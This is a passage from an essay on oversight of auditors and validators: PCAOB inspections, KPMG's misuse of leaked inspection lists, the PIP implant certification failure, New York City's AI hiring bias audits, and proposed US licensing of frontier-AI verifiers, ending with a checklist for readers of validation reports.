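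PCAOB inspectors look for audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. They found this in 34% of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

The PCAOB blamed the earlier rise partly on remote work and staff turnover during the pandemic. It credited the fall in 2024 to changes at the firms, such as closer supervision. Both explanations are plausible, but inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rates also depend on which audits are chosen. An audit is deficient when the auditor hasn't done enough work to support its opinion, and the accounts may still be correct.

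Better evidence that inspection helps comes from countries that refused to allow PCAOB inspections. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies and found that those the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries were not chosen at random, but the comparison at least shows a difference in what auditors told investors, which matters more than how well they documented their work.

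Inspections work only if the auditor doesn't know which files the inspectors will open. After poor inspection results, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, through people it had hired from the board and a contact still there. Its staff then revised the files for some finished audits. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams.

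The inspectors also need political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the provision did not survive in the Senate. An AI regulator that found fault with a third of all validations could expect similar attempts to abolish it.

### The PIP breast implants

In Europe, manufacturers of many medical devices need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private firm that the manufacturer chooses and pays. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to check its breast implants. For years, PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants.

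TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. The French regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

A victim argued in the German courts that the purchase records would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts were tougher, and in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud was discovered, an appeals court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent. TÜV Rheinland argued, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too, but a certifier isn't much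 use if it can't catch manufacturers that try to deceive it.

The European rules on medical devices that took effect in 2021 deal with most of these failures. Certifiers must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. National authorities monitor the certifiers, and experts from the European Commission and other countries help assess them.

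The new rules also left manufacturers waiting in long queues, because every certifier had to qualify again and few did so quickly. In 2023 the EU, fearing that hospitals would run short, postponed its deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028. A government that licenses AI validators should expect a similar bottleneck, because there are far fewer of them than device certifiers.

### New York City's bias audits

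New York City has already tried compulsory validation of AI. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers tools that score or classify job candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor.

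The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, and divides each rate by the highest. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a very low one and keep using the tool, though it might lose a discrimination lawsuit. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or whether the tool can tell good candidates from bad ones.

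In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. The students found 18. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgment, for example if its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because nobody outside can tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt.

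The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 on how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department relied on complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same companies.

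That comparison is a check on the enforcer, and a few people with web browsers could do it. The department said it would act on most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and law firms told employers to expect stricter enforcement in 2026. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but it won't make them more informative unless the city also changes what they must cover and lets fewer employers exempt themselves.

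Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use is a separate violation, so a year of violations could in theory cost more than $500,000. But the city had received two complaints in two years. An employer who knew this had little reason to worry about the fines and some reason to worry that posting a bad ratio would attract lawsuits.

### The White House accord and accreditation

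Nobody has a comparable duty to check the validators of frontier AI. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. It calls for a company's own team to check its safety controls and for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether those controls work. It also calls for a board committee to receive the findings and make sure the company fixes the problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it was only "a start".

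The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an external evaluator, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a team that spends months with its internal models, and the other might hire the consultancy that designed its controls.

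Desai wants evaluators to have minimum qualifications, disclose their conflicts and undergo independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. A recognized body accredits a firm after checking that it is competent and impartial enough to do certain assessments, often by reading its files and watching its staff work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain if buyers insisted on it, but her description of the gap is accurate.

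Accreditation has the practical advantage that much of it already exists. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organization should manage its AI systems, and a companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for the firms that certify organizations against it. Accountants are moving into the field too. Desai describes a joint offering from their professional body, the AICPA, and the company AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 security examination with the quarterly technical tests of AI agents that AIUC's certification requires.

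Frequent retesting helps because an agent can change a great deal in a year. But a certificate for how a company manages AI does not establish that a particular model is safe. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system while PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone. An accredited firm with good records could make the same mistake about a frontier model, especially if its staff have worked mainly on passwords and access logs. Desai acknowledges that AI assurance also needs people who understand how models behave, and that neither kind of expert is automatically qualified to assess everything.

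### The draft Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a much more detailed licensing system in their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They released the 269-page discussion draft for comment on June 4, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license "independent verification organizations". Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one within a year of enactment and get an audit every six months.

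To get a license, a verifier would submit its methods, show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from. The head of the center would have to revoke the license if the verifier lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. Developers would have to give verifiers unredacted records and access to staff and systems, but could impose narrow security limits, which the verifier would have to describe in its report.

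The draft includes three of the four ways to check a validator:

- **Files.** Verifiers and developers would keep the full reports and supporting material for at least five years, and the center could see them on request.
- **Repetition.** The center could order an extra audit to reproduce a verifier's findings or to see whether the developer had fixed a fault.
- **Liability.** The verifier's lead partner would sign a statement that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. But the draft protects verifiers from most lawsuits.
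- **Planted faults.** The draft does not mention them, though the center could probably require them through its rules on licensing.

The protection from lawsuits is very broad. If a catastrophic risk from an approved model materialized, people could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed its obligations under the law and the center's guidance could not be guilty of willful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied. The section forbids verifiers to misrepresent their findings but sets no fine for them, although it sets fines for developers of up to $1 million per violation per day.

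Supporters can make a fair case for limiting verifiers' liability. Unlimited liability adds little deterrence for a verifier that a far smaller penalty would ruin. It might also drive away large, careful firms, which have the most to lose, and leave the work to firms that could go bankrupt instead of paying. But Congress could limit liability without granting complete immunity by capping damages at, say, ten times the audit fee and requiring insurance for that amount. An insurer would then have its own reason to check the verifier's work.

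With immunity, a verifier would mainly fear losing its license. That could be a strong deterrent, because a verifier with four equal clients would lose all of them at once. If a harsh report would cut its chance of keeping one client by 40 percentage points, it would expect to lose less business by being honest whenever the chance of losing its license for a false report was above 10%. But the whole section would expire three years after enactment. If missed faults usually took a year to be discovered, a verifier could approve any system in the last year without risking its license, unless it expected Congress to renew the law.

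The developer would also choose and pay its own verifier, and the reporting rules would only require disclosure of this arrangement. The center could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers itself, and the draft's licensing fees could help pay for the staff.

A verifier would have to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The draft defines risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Two honest verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model's benefits to medicine outweigh a small chance of disaster. A court or inspector would find it very hard to show that either was wrong.

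### Where the legislation stands

On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It would require independent audits and set duties according to a developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). OpenAI backs the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

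The House has moved slowly. In late August, one member was still pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

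States have mostly retreated from compulsory audits. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 a state senator proposed that California's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, with some protection from lawsuits for developers that earned a certificate, but the bill stalled. The law California adopted in September 2025 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any.

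Federal legislation could also stop states from trying again. The June draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress did this and its own licensing system started slowly, developers might have no working audit requirement for a year or more.

### Whether licensing would come too early

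Some people who want better validation have reason to oppose licensing validators now. There is no agreed method for showing that a frontier model is safe. If a government approves today's methods, validators may keep using them long after better ones exist. Large audit firms know how to fill in license applications, but a group of five researchers with a new way to detect deception may not have the time. Although SR 11-7 was guidance rather than a licensing requirement, bankers complained that validation became more prescriptive under it than regulators had intended.

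The June draft tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, but that might not be enough. A verifier could lose its license if departing from its approved plan seriously impaired its work, so a cautious one would follow the plan even when a strange result suggested a better test.

New York's experience supports part of this objection. The city fixed a simple formula early, and auditors now calculate it whether or not it is the most useful thing to know about a hiring tool. But New York doesn't license its auditors. Box-ticking took hold there because the law specified the calculation in detail and left almost everything else open. Waiting also lets developers keep choosing evaluators by whatever standard suits them.

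The best compromise is probably to license validators for their conduct and skill and let them choose their methods. A license would require independence, complete records and cooperation with surprise inspections. Applicants would also have to find a reasonable share of the faults that examiners had planted. The five researchers could then qualify on skill, and a large firm with a polished manual could fail if it found too few faults. Validators would learn which kinds of fault to expect, so the examiners would have to keep changing them. Licenses that last a year or two would make it easier to correct early mistakes.

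### A checklist for readers

Most people who receive a validation report can't inspect the validator's files or plant faults, but they can still ask these questions. If they can't get answers to the first two from the report or its author, the report isn't a sound basis for a decision.

1. What exact claim did the validator test, and is it the claim that matters for this decision?
2. Which version of the system did she test, and is that the version people will use?
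3. Who chose her and who paid her, and what would a harsh report have cost her?
4. What did she ask to see and not get?
5. Which tests did she design and run herself, and what result would have counted as a failure?
6. How high could the failure rate be without her tests having revealed it?
7. Who could edit or redact the report, and would she reach the same conclusion without the missing evidence?
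8. Was the decision still open when she started, and what changed because of her work?
9. Which faults remain open, who has to fix each one, and who will check?
10. Has anyone inspected her files, repeated her tests or tried her on planted faults, and how did she do?
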